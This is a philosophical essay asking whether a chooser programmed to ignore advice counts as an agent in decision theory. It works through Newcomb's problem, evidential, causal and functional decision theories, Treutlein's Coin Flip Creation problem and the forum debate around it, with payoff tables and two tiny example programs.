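# Can an Agent Programmed to Ignore Advice Count as an Agent in Decision Theory?

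## What decision theory assumes about the chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. It draws on philosophy, probability theory and statistics. Its central rule is to list the things the agent could do, work out how well each is likely to turn out, and pick the best. Applying this rule depends on what "could" means. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella could take it or leave it. But philosophers also test decision theories on stranger choosers: people whose choice somebody has already predicted, people whose genes incline them toward one option, computer programs that print the same answer to every question and, in one story, people whom a powerful being built to choose one way or the other on the toss of a coin.

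It is unclear whether it makes sense to ask what something ought to choose for everything that makes choices. If something will produce the same output whatever anyone tells it, advising it is pointless, and perhaps it is not an agent in the sense required by decision theory. But in a deterministic world every chooser will do exactly one thing, and few people want to conclude that such a world contains no agents.

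### Newcomb's problem

Most of these stories descend from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor, whom many later writers call Omega, studied the chooser and forecast the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the chooser does now can change the contents. Omega is usually right, and the chooser knows all of this.

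| | Opaque box empty (Omega forecast two-boxing) | Opaque box full (Omega forecast one-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Suppose the chooser cares only about money, and let q be the probability that Omega's prediction is correct, whether the chooser takes one box or two. A one-boxer gets the million when Omega is right, so one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain, and the million as well when Omega is wrong, so two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.5005, so Omega needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for a follower of EDT to take one box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an accuracy of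 95% and counts in pounds, which makes one-boxing worth £950,000 and two-boxing £51,000.

The requirement that q be the same for both groups matters because a predictor can be right most of the time without any skill at telling them apart. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and Omega always predicts two-boxing. Omega is then right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing is worth nothing and even a follower of EDT should take both. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) rules out such cases by making equal accuracy a condition of a genuine Newcomb problem.

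Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Taking only the opaque box does not put money in it, so a follower of CDT uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The textbook supports this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The chooser therefore knows what the advice would be without hearing it, and might as well follow it.

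One-boxers reply that they mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, Omega gave the one-boxers a better pair of options, and the one-boxers then chose the worse option in that pair. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

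Logical decision theories are a newer family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Their followers ask which output of their decision procedure would be best, counting every place where somebody runs or simulates that procedure. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the chooser and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so does the other. A chooser who thinks this way does not consider the possibility that she two-boxes when a competent Omega has predicted one-boxing, just as she does not consider the possibility that the calculators disagree. She therefore chooses between one-boxing with a box that is probably full and two-boxing with a box that is probably empty, and she one-boxes. This reasoning requires her to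 suppose that a mathematical function has an output that may be logically impossible for it, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists. The view is also much disputed among philosophers. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper, and he published his critical report as *On Functional Decision Theory*.

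### What a decision problem takes as given

All three kinds of theory start with options, which are the things the chooser might do, and states, which are the ways the world might be that affect the result. Each pairing of an option with a state has an outcome. Numbers represent how likely the states are and how good the outcomes are. In Newcomb's problem, the options are the rows of the table, the states are its columns and the outcomes are its cells.

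Decision theory also assumes that the chooser can take any of the options, though this assumption does not appear in the table. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that the principle of maximising utility evaluates a choice only if the agent can adopt any of the options immediately and at will. The entry uses this condition to set aside long sequences of choices, since nobody can carry out next year's decisions today. Read strictly, the condition also applies to anything that was always going to take both boxes. If it could not have taken only one, one-boxing was not among its options, and it had no decision problem to get right or wrong.

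Neal builds something similar into the puzzle. After the boxes are filled, his participants go into a deliberation room with ample time and writing materials, and they are free to change their minds. He means "free" in the ordinary sense, which need not imply that their choices have no causes. He also insists that the participants include people inclined to think carefully, because he considers it ridiculous to conduct an academic inquiry into what to do if you are not going to think very much.

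"Could have done otherwise" is hard to define when the chooser is a mechanism. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which other actions it could have taken and what would have happened if it had.

Each theory supplies the missing alternatives differently. In the standard formal version of CDT, one draws a causal diagram, cuts every line leading into the chooser's act, and sets the act to "one-box" or "two-box". In functional decision theory, one supposes that the whole decision function has a different output. In EDT, one supposes that the act has occurred and updates one's beliefs, which doesn't work if the act had probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exclude acts of probability zero, so a chooser already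 certain of two-boxing has nothing to compare it with.

None of this settles whether the chooser could actually perform the act. The causal calculation works even for a machine whose wiring rules out one-boxing, because the first step is to disconnect the act from its usual causes. The evidential restriction depends on what the chooser is certain of, and a chooser may be wrong about itself in either direction. Anyone applying the formulas must therefore have already distinguished agents from non-agents, because the formulas can't be used to do so.

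### Three jobs a decision theory can do

How much this matters depends on what a decision theory is used for. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, distinguishes guiding action from the normative role of assessing choices. A theory that guides action lets an agent reason its way to one of the courses of action it believes are available. Work on artificial agents also uses decision theory to specify a procedure to build.

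Advice presupposes a chooser who has not yet decided and who can understand the advice and act on it. If nothing anyone says can change the act, advice about it is pointless, even if it is correct.

Evaluating a choice assumes less about the chooser than advising does. Long after a race, one can judge that a gambler bet badly, even if the gambler has never heard of expected utility and would have ignored a lecture on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes between maximising expected utility as a procedure for making a decision and as a standard for judging a decision already made. On the encyclopedia's own condition, however, the judge must still assume that the gambler could have bet otherwise.

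When decision theory is used to design a machine, the engineer must have options, but the machine may have none. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of a process that takes in a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision, as an ideal for real machines to approximate. If an engineer asks which machine to send into Newcomb's problem before Omega has made its prediction, almost anyone would say to build a one-boxer. A follower of CDT can agree, since building a one-boxer now causes Omega to fill the box later, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act for whoever is standing in front of the boxes. The encyclopedia describes a position of this kind, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

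If we rank designs by how much money they end up with in Newcomb's problem, a machine that can only one-box does as well as one that reasons its way to one-boxing. The ranking doesn't depend on whether either machine is an agent. We should therefore be careful with arguments that move from a claim about what to build ("things built like this end up rich") to advice ("this is how an agent should choose").

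Yudkowsky and Soares are comfortable reading the formula for EDT as a constraint on how to evaluate acts, as advice about what information an agent needs, or as an algorithm that a person could follow or an engineer could program. The formula does seem to allow all three readings, but they may not make the same demands on whatever is doing the choosing.

A method for scoring decision theories can easily build in an assumption about the chooser, as a recent proposal does. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining an intervention, such as education or policy, that makes a whole population follow a theory, and then measuring how well people do. In his definitions, an agent's theory and its picture of the world together determine its act, so enforcing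 a theory also fixes the act. Someone who received the education but behaved exactly as before would not count as following the theory, and we could not infer from the theory's score what that person ought to do.

### Three ways to be fixed in advance

People who doubt that a chooser is an agent often say that its act was fixed in advance. The phrase can mean at least three things.

An act can be fixed in the sense that prior causes determined it, so that only one output was possible given the chooser's earlier state and everything that had reached the chooser since. A calculator is deterministic in this sense, yet it gives different answers to different sums. Decision theorists mostly do not think that being deterministic in this way disqualifies something as an agent. Sjölander even defines an agent as one particular setting of the background factors in a causal model, which determines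 everything else about the agent, including what it does.

A correct prediction of an act reflects what the predictor worked out, and it does not imply that the act was determined. A predictor may be right about a chooser whose choices are slightly random, and an act may be fully determined without anyone having tried to predict it. Accurate prediction also does not require access to the mechanism behind the choice. Neal argues that ordinary statistical patterns, in age or course grades for example, would make predictions accurate enough for evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to recommend different acts.

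Some philosophers have questioned whether a chooser can deliberate while holding predictions about what she will choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that deliberating prevents an agent from having any degree of belief about what she will do. James Joyce replied that she may have one, but that if she regards herself as free, she need not match it to the evidence she had beforehand. On either view, she can deliberate even if Omega has already predicted her choice.

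Finally, it can mean that the act was input-insensitive: the chooser would have given the same output for every input in some range. Two small programs show how this differs from the other two. The first reads a message:

```
message = input()
reply = "one-box" if message == "take one box" else "two-box"
print(reply)
```

The second does not:

```
print("two-box")
```

Suppose that Omega has read both programs and knows that the first will receive the message "good morning". Both will print "two-box". Prior causes determine both outputs, Omega has predicted both correctly, and both programs collect $1,000. They differ only in that, if the message had been "take one box", the first would have printed "one-box" and the second would still have printed "two-box".

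An input-insensitive program like the second is always deterministic, and anyone who has read it can predict what it will do, which may be why people tend to confuse the three ideas. But a program can be deterministic and predictable and still respond to its input, as the first program shows.

Insensitivity also depends on which inputs we consider. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever probability she gives to the opaque box being full, so over that range her output is as constant as the one-line program's. Her output is constant because the probability cancels out when she compares the two options. If the transparent box held a bill for $1,000 that she had to pay on taking it, instead of $1,000 in cash, she would leave that box behind, while the one-line program would still print "two-box".

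The three-line program is sensitive to advice in a way that the one-line program is not, but it is also a weak candidate for agency. It only compares one string of characters with another, so it would ignore any argument for one-boxing, however good, that did not consist of the words "take one box". This kind of sensitivity may therefore not be what makes something an agent, which leaves open which kind of fixedness, if any, stops something from being one.

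## Agents built by a coin flip to take one box or two

Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, described a version of Newcomb's problem that he calls the Coin Flip Creation problem. Omega, which predicts flawlessly and never lies, shows you the usual two boxes and tells you that it created you after flipping a coin. If the coin came up heads, Omega built you to one-box in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it came up tails, Omega built you to two-box and left the opaque box empty. Omega does not tell you how the coin landed. Do you take one box or both?

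Treutlein wanted a case that favours EDT from a family of problems that many writers use against it. One of these is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Refraining would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it would not remove the lesion. Critics conclude that EDT is wrong because following it would mean refraining. In Treutlein's problem, the coin corresponds to the lesion because it causes both the act and the outcome. He hoped that even people who would smoke in the lesion problem would want to one-box in his. He adapted the story from Caspar Oesterheld's problem about a two-boxing gene.

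### How Omega secures the act

"We don't know how Omega made sure what your decision would be", Treutlein writes. Omega may have put CDT or EDT into your source code, or it may have added one hard-coded rule to a messy human brain. The story can be read either way, and the reading makes a large difference to whether the chooser's thinking affects what it does.

On the hard-coded reading, a fixed rule produces the act whatever the agent concludes. A tails agent might decide that one-boxing is best and still take both boxes. On the installed-theory reading, Omega gives the agent a decision theory that leads it by reasoning to the act the coin selected. A tails agent might have CDT, for example, and take both boxes because it has worked out that two-boxing is $1,000 better. If the contents of the transparent box were different, it might act differently.

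A commenter on Treutlein's post told a story that fits the hard-coded reading. Three gurus raise orphans, one teaching CDT, one EDT and one a logical decision theory. Omega flips its coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. Both of the CDT guru's pupils try to take both boxes. One succeeds, and the other finds that he has taken one box and won the million. Both of the EDT guru's pupils try to take one box, but one of them ends up with two boxes and $1,000. The commenter objects that Omega has separated what these children do from what they intend to do, so the heads child's million does not count in favor of EDT.

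Treutlein replied that Omega could instead have built the tails children so that they never found the case for one-boxing convincing. They would then reason their way to two-boxing, and none of them would want to take one box and find themselves taking both. This reply shifts the story to the installed-theory reading.

Suppose Omega installs EDT in heads agents and CDT in tails agents. A heads agent that knows this, and knows which theory it has, can infer before choosing that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing would bring no further good news. If it allows even a tiny chance that it will two-box despite Omega's efforts, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 to it and one-boxing $1,000,000, so EDT favours two-boxing. For Omega's plan to work, the agent must be unsure which theory it has, or Omega must have installed something other than plain EDT. Treutlein mentions a similar difficulty for the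 smoking lesion. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. He also holds that an agent with complete knowledge of its source code must still treat its decision as uncertain while deciding.

### What the theories recommend

A follower of EDT who doesn't know how the coin landed reasons that if she one-boxes, the coin came up heads and she gets $1,000,000, and if she two-boxes, it came up tails and she gets $1,000. So she expects $999,000 more if she one-boxes. Treutlein adds that the link between coin and act need not be perfect. If Omega's construction works with the same probability after heads as after tails, the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once that probability exceeds 50.05%.

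A follower of CDT holds the contents of the box fixed while comparing the acts. The coin is fair, so before she has any view about what she will do, she gives the box a 0.5 chance of being full:

- One-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000.
- Two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

A follower of CDT two-boxes, as she does in Newcomb's problem. Her calculation includes payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, although nobody in Treutlein's story receives either amount. Treutlein objects in the comments that followers of CDT reason about histories that could not happen, such as two-boxing in a world where the opaque box is full, while followers of EDT compare only consistent histories. A defender of CDT can answer that every theory of choice has to consider acts the chooser will not perform. Treutlein grants that his objection is probably a weak point, if it is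 a point at all.

Treutlein expects timeless decision theory to give the same answer as CDT here, even though its followers one-box in the original Newcomb's problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) proposes that an agent should represent itself as a computational process whose output may be correlated with the output of other processes. Omega's prediction in Newcomb's problem comes from such a process, because Omega has to work out what the agent's reasoning will produce, but the coin flip involves no reasoning about the agent. The agent is unsure both what its own computation will output and how the coin fell, and Treutlein sees no way for a timeless decision theorist to treat these as one uncertainty. The theorist therefore keeps the chance of a full box at 0.5 and takes the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in defending functional decision theory,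 which has replaced the timeless version. They one-box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor builds a model of the agent, and they smoke in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not.

People who discussed the post disagreed about updateless decision theory. Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by asking readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that can access its own source code and all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. Treutlein guessed that a follower of this theory would treat her code as hers to write from scratch, and would therefore ignore any link between the coin and the code and two-box. He thought this was a mistake, because rewriting her code is also a physical event, and the coin may have determined its outcome. But he said he was unsure how the theory works.

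One commenter, who had spent years implementing updateless theory as logical formulas, thought that a selfish follower of the theory would one-box. Anyone who knows the story can prove "if I one-box, there is money in the box". On this commenter's version of the theory, the agent needs only this proof, not a proof that there is money in the box or that she will one-box. Vladimir Nesov also favoured one-boxing. He argued that an agent who one-boxes cannot turn up in the tails world, because Omega would have put some other agent there, so she is choosing which of the two worlds to live in.

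Both commenters thought that the choice hardly matters to an agent who cares equally about whoever ends up in each world. If both outcomes of the coin occur somewhere, one agent gets $1,000,000 and another gets $1,000 whatever she does. Treutlein replied that an updateless theorist who reasons in Nesov's way should also refuse to smoke in the lesion problem, and might then agree with an updateless form of EDT everywhere. He would welcome that, since he thinks EDT is easier to state formally. The dispute is about how much an agent may infer from the guarantee that one-boxers find money. The commenters use the guarantee directly, while Treutlein's imagined two-boxing updateless agent would want to know whether her computation helped put the money there. Dai's description of the theory is too general to settle which of them is applying it correctly.

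### Version 2, where Omega also simulates the choice

In Treutlein's Version 2 of the problem, Omega flips the coin and creates you as before, but then it simulates your decision and puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulated you takes one box.

Treutlein thinks a follower of updateless theory would probably one-box in this version, since a simulation of her decision now determines what is in the box. Timeless and functional theorists have the same reason to one-box. But heads agents still one-box and collect $1,000,000, and tails agents still two-box and collect $1,000. Treutlein finds it confusing that the best decision should change when the correlation between the act and the payoff stays the same.

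The two versions do differ in what would happen if Omega's construction failed and an agent did the opposite of what the coin selected:

| Coin and act | Payoff in Version 1 | Payoff in Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tails, agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Heads, agent two-boxes after all | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Tails, agent one-boxes after all | $0 | $1,000,000 |

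The last two rows assume that Omega's simulation is accurate even when its construction of the agent is not. An agent who one-boxes against the coin gets the million in Version 2 and nothing in Version 1. Someone who thinks a choice should depend on what would have followed from a different output therefore has a reason to treat the versions differently. Treutlein can reply that Omega never fails, so the last two rows describe impossible cases. The puzzle about Version 2 is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already think that decisions should be based on correlations.

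### The payoff before the coin lands

Consider an agent whom Omega is about to create, in either version. It has an even chance of each outcome, so its expected payoff is

0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500.

This calculation doesn't use any decision theory. Everyone has the same expected payoff here because the coin decides who will be a one-boxer, whereas in the original Newcomb's problem, reliable one-boxers can expect far more than reliable two-boxers.

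On the hard-coded reading, followers of every theory also end up equally rich on average, because each guru's two pupils collect $1,001,000 between them, an average of $500,500. On the installed-theory reading, the followers of EDT may all be millionaires and the followers of CDT may all have $1,000. This difference doesn't count in EDT's favor, because Omega gave EDT only to agents whose box it had already filled.

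In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells separates doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. He uses this distinction to decide when a difference in wealth reflects how well people choose. In his Bluecomb example, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you appear to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets far richer, but nobody should copy his choice, because he gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the second box.

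Wells contrasts this with the Coin Toss case. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Dudley always pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. Watson never pays and gains $1,000 a month on average. Both men get good boxes equally often, so the gap in their results does reflect their choices.

Omega's coin is as fair as the one in Coin Toss, and everyone has the same prospects before it lands. But it determines both whether an agent is built to take one box or two and what the box contains. By the time they choose, the one-boxers all face full boxes and the two-boxers all face empty ones, as if Omega had sorted them by eye colour. By Wells's standard, their winnings are therefore not evidence of which of them chose well. A defender of EDT can reply that Blue knows the colour of his eyes, which is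 why Wells agrees that EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. A coin-flip agent doesn't know how the coin fell, so one-boxing gives the agent evidence that it doesn't give Blue. Wells, who favours CDT, would not accept this evidence as a reason to one-box, and he makes the same complaint about unequal opportunities in Newcomb's problem itself.

### Whether there is a decision to make

In 2022 Heighn, an online writer who defends functional decision theory, replied that both sides were wrong to try to answer Treutlein's question. Heighn approaches Newcomb's problem by asking which decision procedure one would want to run. That question has a good answer there, because Omega examines the procedure before filling the box, and an agent with a one-boxing procedure gets the million. Heighn argues that the same question makes no sense in the Coin Flip Creation problem, because the coin settles which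 procedure you run and what you get. After heads, Omega has turned the agent into a one-boxer, so there is no follower of functional decision theory left to advise. After tails, the functional decision theorist two-boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $0, and misses the million because of the coin. Heighn concludes that this is not a proper decision problem and that no theory can get it right or wrong.

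The $500,500 calculation supports part of this. You would have no reason to pay for a lesson in decision theory before Omega flipped its coin, since Omega would overwrite whatever you learned. A designer comparing decision theories would also learn nothing from the problem.

Heighn's argument is weaker as a claim about the agent in front of the boxes. Heighn considers heads and tails separately, each with the result already known, but the agent does not know the result. Heighn also says that two-boxing is the right decision after tails. If an agent whose procedure came from a coin can decide rightly after tails, it is hard to see why an agent that received EDT after heads should have nothing to decide. And "which procedure do I want to run?" arguably does have an answer, since anyone in the story would rather turn out to be a one-boxer, even though the agent cannot act on that wish.

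Richard Jeffrey, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, once made a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2006) reports that Jeffrey came to believe people in Newcomb problems have so much evidence linking their acts to the state of the world that they cannot regard their choices as causes of the outcome. He concluded that they cannot see themselves as choosing freely and are not making decisions. Heighn needs an argument that doesn't exclude Newcomb's problem, because it is the main example used to argue for functional decision theory.

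Joyce answered Jeffrey by arguing that what a deliberating agent believes she is about to do is closely tied to the immediate causes of her act. When she makes up her mind, she creates new evidence about her act, which can outweigh any correlations she already knew about. On the installed-theory reading, a coin-flip agent seems able to say the same, since her decision produces the act. On the hard-coded reading she cannot, because the rule can make her take two boxes even when she is quite sure she is about to take one. Joyce's answer therefore defends Newcomb's problem against Jeffrey's objection, but it defends Treutlein's problem against Heighn's only on the installed-theory reading.

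Academic work also supports the idea that there can be a right choice even when things outside the agent's control settle in advance what the agent will do. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the world is deterministic, and you must either raise your arm or leave it down. Either way, you are betting that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you will leave it down.

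| | The past guarantees arm down | The past does not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, the proposition is false and you lose $1. If you leave it down, the proposition is true and you win $1. Yet raising it pays $9 more than leaving it down whether the proposition is true or false, and nothing you do now affects the past, so the standard versions of CDT recommend raising it. Ahmed and Kment think this is plainly wrong.

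Kment concludes that you should follow EDT if you assume that facts unaffected by your decision determine what you will do, and CDT if you assume that they don't. If you are unsure, you should average the two theories' assessments, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, this rule seems to favour one-boxing, because your decision doesn't affect the coin or how Omega built you, and Omega has told you that these determine your act. Kment takes no position on whether such a person is free. In Ahmed's bet, however, the past presumably causes your act through your thinking about the bet, as on the installed-theory reading. If your act instead follows from a rule that works regardless of what you think, Ahmed's example gives little support to treating it as a decision.

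### Rewriting the player

Another participant in the discussion of Heighn's reply asked why anyone found these problems interesting. The participant argued that if a game may modify the agent that enters it, it is trivial to make any agent do badly, however good its theory was beforehand. A commenter on Treutlein's original post was similarly wary of problems that are not compatible with every decision algorithm. If Bob always one-boxes, the commenter argued, Omega cannot put Bob in the problem after tails and could only put in somebody else.

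Defenders of logical decision theories already think that theories should be compared only on certain problems. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, the problem is unfair, and the fact that other agents miss out on the money is no argument for EDT. *Fair problem class*, a short reference entry, gives another example, in which a $10 prize goes only to agents who choose X over Y because X comes earlier in the alphabet. This problem is unfair because the prize depends on how agents decide as well as on what they choose.

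In Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea, a problem is decision-determined if no step of the mechanism that produces the payoff refers to any property of the agent except what sort of choice the agent makes. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because Omega looks only at whether the agent will one-box. A problem can fail this test even if everyone who made the same choice received the same payoff. Yudkowsky imagines a choice between two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who ever took B was ill for a month, but they all happened to have a gene that made B bad for them, and people without the gene would have been ill for only a day. The record makes the illness seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, when it also depended on the gene.

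In Version 1 of Treutlein's problem, everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000, so choices and payoffs line up as neatly as they do for the vaccines. But Omega fills the box according to the coin and never looks at the agent's decision. In Version 2 Omega does look at the decision, and that step would pass Yudkowsky's test. In both versions, however, the coin has already determined what sort of choice the agent will make. Yudkowsky's definition presupposes an agent who comes to the problem with a way of choosing, but here the problem supplies one. The complaint about rewriting the player therefore applies to both versions, though they differ in whether the payoffs are fair. Neither version is biased against a particular theory in the way the EDT-loving mind reader is, since Omega's coin favours no one in advance.

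A defender of EDT need not accept these restrictions. Schwarz objects that when Yudkowsky and Soares say the outcome must "depend" only on the agent's behaviour, they do not say which kind of dependence they mean. If they mean evidential dependence, Version 1 is completely fair, because anyone who learns what the agent did can tell exactly what it was paid. EDT then does best in a fair problem. A causal decision theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. Schwarz finds no independent standard of fairness on which functional decision theory always comes out ahead, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has yet formalised fairness satisfactorily. Excluding Version 1 because the coin fills the box therefore assumes much of what Treutlein was disputing. It is a better objection that the game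 rewrites the player, because that does not depend on any view about evidence and causes.

### What the agent can learn from its own act

Treutlein concedes more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He says that the story does not really look like a decision problem from the outside, because an observer would just see Omega forcing someone to pick one option. He also says that it has no direct bearing on which decision theory to program into an AI, since nobody would flip a coin before building one. When readers object that they have no choice, he answers that physics determines everyone's choices. He claims only that, from the inside, the evidence an agent gets from its own acts can help it achieve its goals, and that there is no reason to ignore such evidence.

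The strength of this claim depends on how Omega secured the act. On the hard-coded reading, the agent learns nothing about the coin by reaching a conclusion. Both of the EDT guru's pupils conclude that they should take one box, but only one of them has a full box in front of her. Each gets her evidence when her hand closes on one box or both, which is too late to use it in deciding. On the installed-theory reading, Omega lets only heads agents become convinced by the case for one-boxing. An agent that knows this and becomes convinced has found out that the opaque box is full before opening it. Treutlein is right that this is real evidence and that the agent gets it by deliberating. It is less clear that the evidence helps the agent achieve anything, because a tails agent who understood all of this would still find the case for two-boxing more convincing.

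## The objection that coin-flip agents cannot take advice

If Omega has made a tails agent find the case for two-boxing more convincing, a friend who argues for one-boxing presumably won't persuade it. A commenter on Heighn's reply to Treutlein based an objection on this. In ordinary decision theory, the commenter wrote, you can imagine that the agent asks you, the reader, how to decide and then does what you say. You can't consistently imagine this of Omega's coin-flip agents, because Omega has programmed them to ignore your answer. The commenter would therefore hesitate to call one of them an agent at all "in respect of this particular action", and thought that they were certainly not rational agents and that nobody should use them to examine whether a decision theory suits rational agents.

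The commenter stressed that being unable to take advice is a much stronger constraint than determinism. A deterministic agent can respond to what it hears, including an explanation of why one act is better than another, just as a calculator gives different answers to different sums. But as the commenter describes Omega's agent, it takes the same boxes whatever you advise.

### The argument in steps

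The comment contains both a claim about agency and a claim about which cases can test a decision theory. They fit together like this:

1. A case can test a decision theory only if the chooser in it is an agent with respect to the choice it faces.
2. Something is an agent with respect to a choice only if what it hears about that choice could change what it does.
3. Nothing a coin-flip agent hears about the boxes could change which boxes it takes.
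4. So a coin-flip agent is not an agent with respect to this choice.
5. So the coin-flip case cannot test a decision theory.

Premise 2 is the advice test. The conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep Treutlein's problem has to reject premise 1, 2 or 3.

Premise 3 goes beyond what Treutlein wrote. In his story, Omega created you "in such a way that you would one-box" or two-box when you met the problem. This specifies what the agent will do, but not what it would have done if somebody had talked to it first. The commenter assumes that Omega made the agent ignore advice, which is certainly true on the hard-coded reading but less obvious on the installed-theory reading.

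### Three strengths of the test

Premise 2 is also vaguer than it looks, because "what it hears" could cover more or less. There are at least three versions of the requirement, from the most demanding to the least:

- This advice could change this act. The chooser must be open to the particular recommendation or argument on offer.
- Some advice could change this act. The chooser may reject the argument on offer, but there must be something one could tell it about the choice that would make a difference.
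- Some input of any kind could change this act, whether or not the input is advice.

In each version, "could" means that we keep the chooser fixed and vary its inputs. The commenter's phrase "whatever you say" suggests the middle version, since it rules out every kind of advice.

The most demanding version excludes too many people. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play about decision theorists, features Professor Causey, who follows CDT and works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and remotely gives a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shocks, and it plays a pleasant melody for anyone who touches it after all. Touching is better in either case, so Causey sticks his finger into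 every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. When a visitor, Ms. Neutra, points out that people who leave the outlets alone don't get shocks, he agrees but keeps touching them.

Neutra's argument can't persuade Causey, but he does respond to new information. He says he recently learned that the outlets one floor up are ordinary and has stopped touching them. If agency required openness to the particular argument on offer, Causey would not count as an agent when he touches an outlet, and neither would anyone else with a settled view about a disputed problem. That would include a committed follower of EDT listening to a follower of CDT.

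The least demanding version has the opposite fault of being too easy to pass. A thermostat passes it, since a change in temperature changes what the thermostat does. The version must also be limited to inputs that leave the chooser in working order. Otherwise almost anything would count as an agent, because a damaging blow would change what it does.

The middle version seems the most useful. The table applies all three versions to some choosers facing Omega's boxes. "This advice" is the argument that you should take one box because one-boxers get rich. "Some advice" includes false information, such as a stranger's lie that there is a $2,000 fee for taking the transparent box. A CDT follower who believed the lie would leave that box behind.

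| Chooser | This advice | Some advice | Any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always prints "two-box" | No | No | No |
| Program that one-boxes on reading "take one box" | Only in those exact words | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary follower of CDT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails agent with a hard-coded rule | No | No | No |
| Tails agent with CDT installed | No | Yes | Yes |

The string-matching program meets the condition in premise 2, although it is a weak candidate for agency. Premise 2 gives only a necessary condition for agency, so the program is not a counterexample to it.

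### Six orphans and three teachers

The three gurus that another commenter described under Treutlein's post raise their pupils from childhood, so they give them about as much advice as anyone could. The table shows what happens to each guru's heads pupil and tails pupil.

| Teacher | What both pupils try to do | Heads pupil | Tails pupil | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
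| EDT | Take one box | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Logical | The same as each other | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each pair of pupils wins the same total whichever of the three teachers they have, because a pupil's winnings depend only on the coin, which makes a difference of $999,000. The teacher would matter if the same six children faced the original Newcomb's problem with a flawless predictor. The EDT teacher's pupils would then collect $2,000,000 between them, and the CDT teacher's pupils would collect $2,000.

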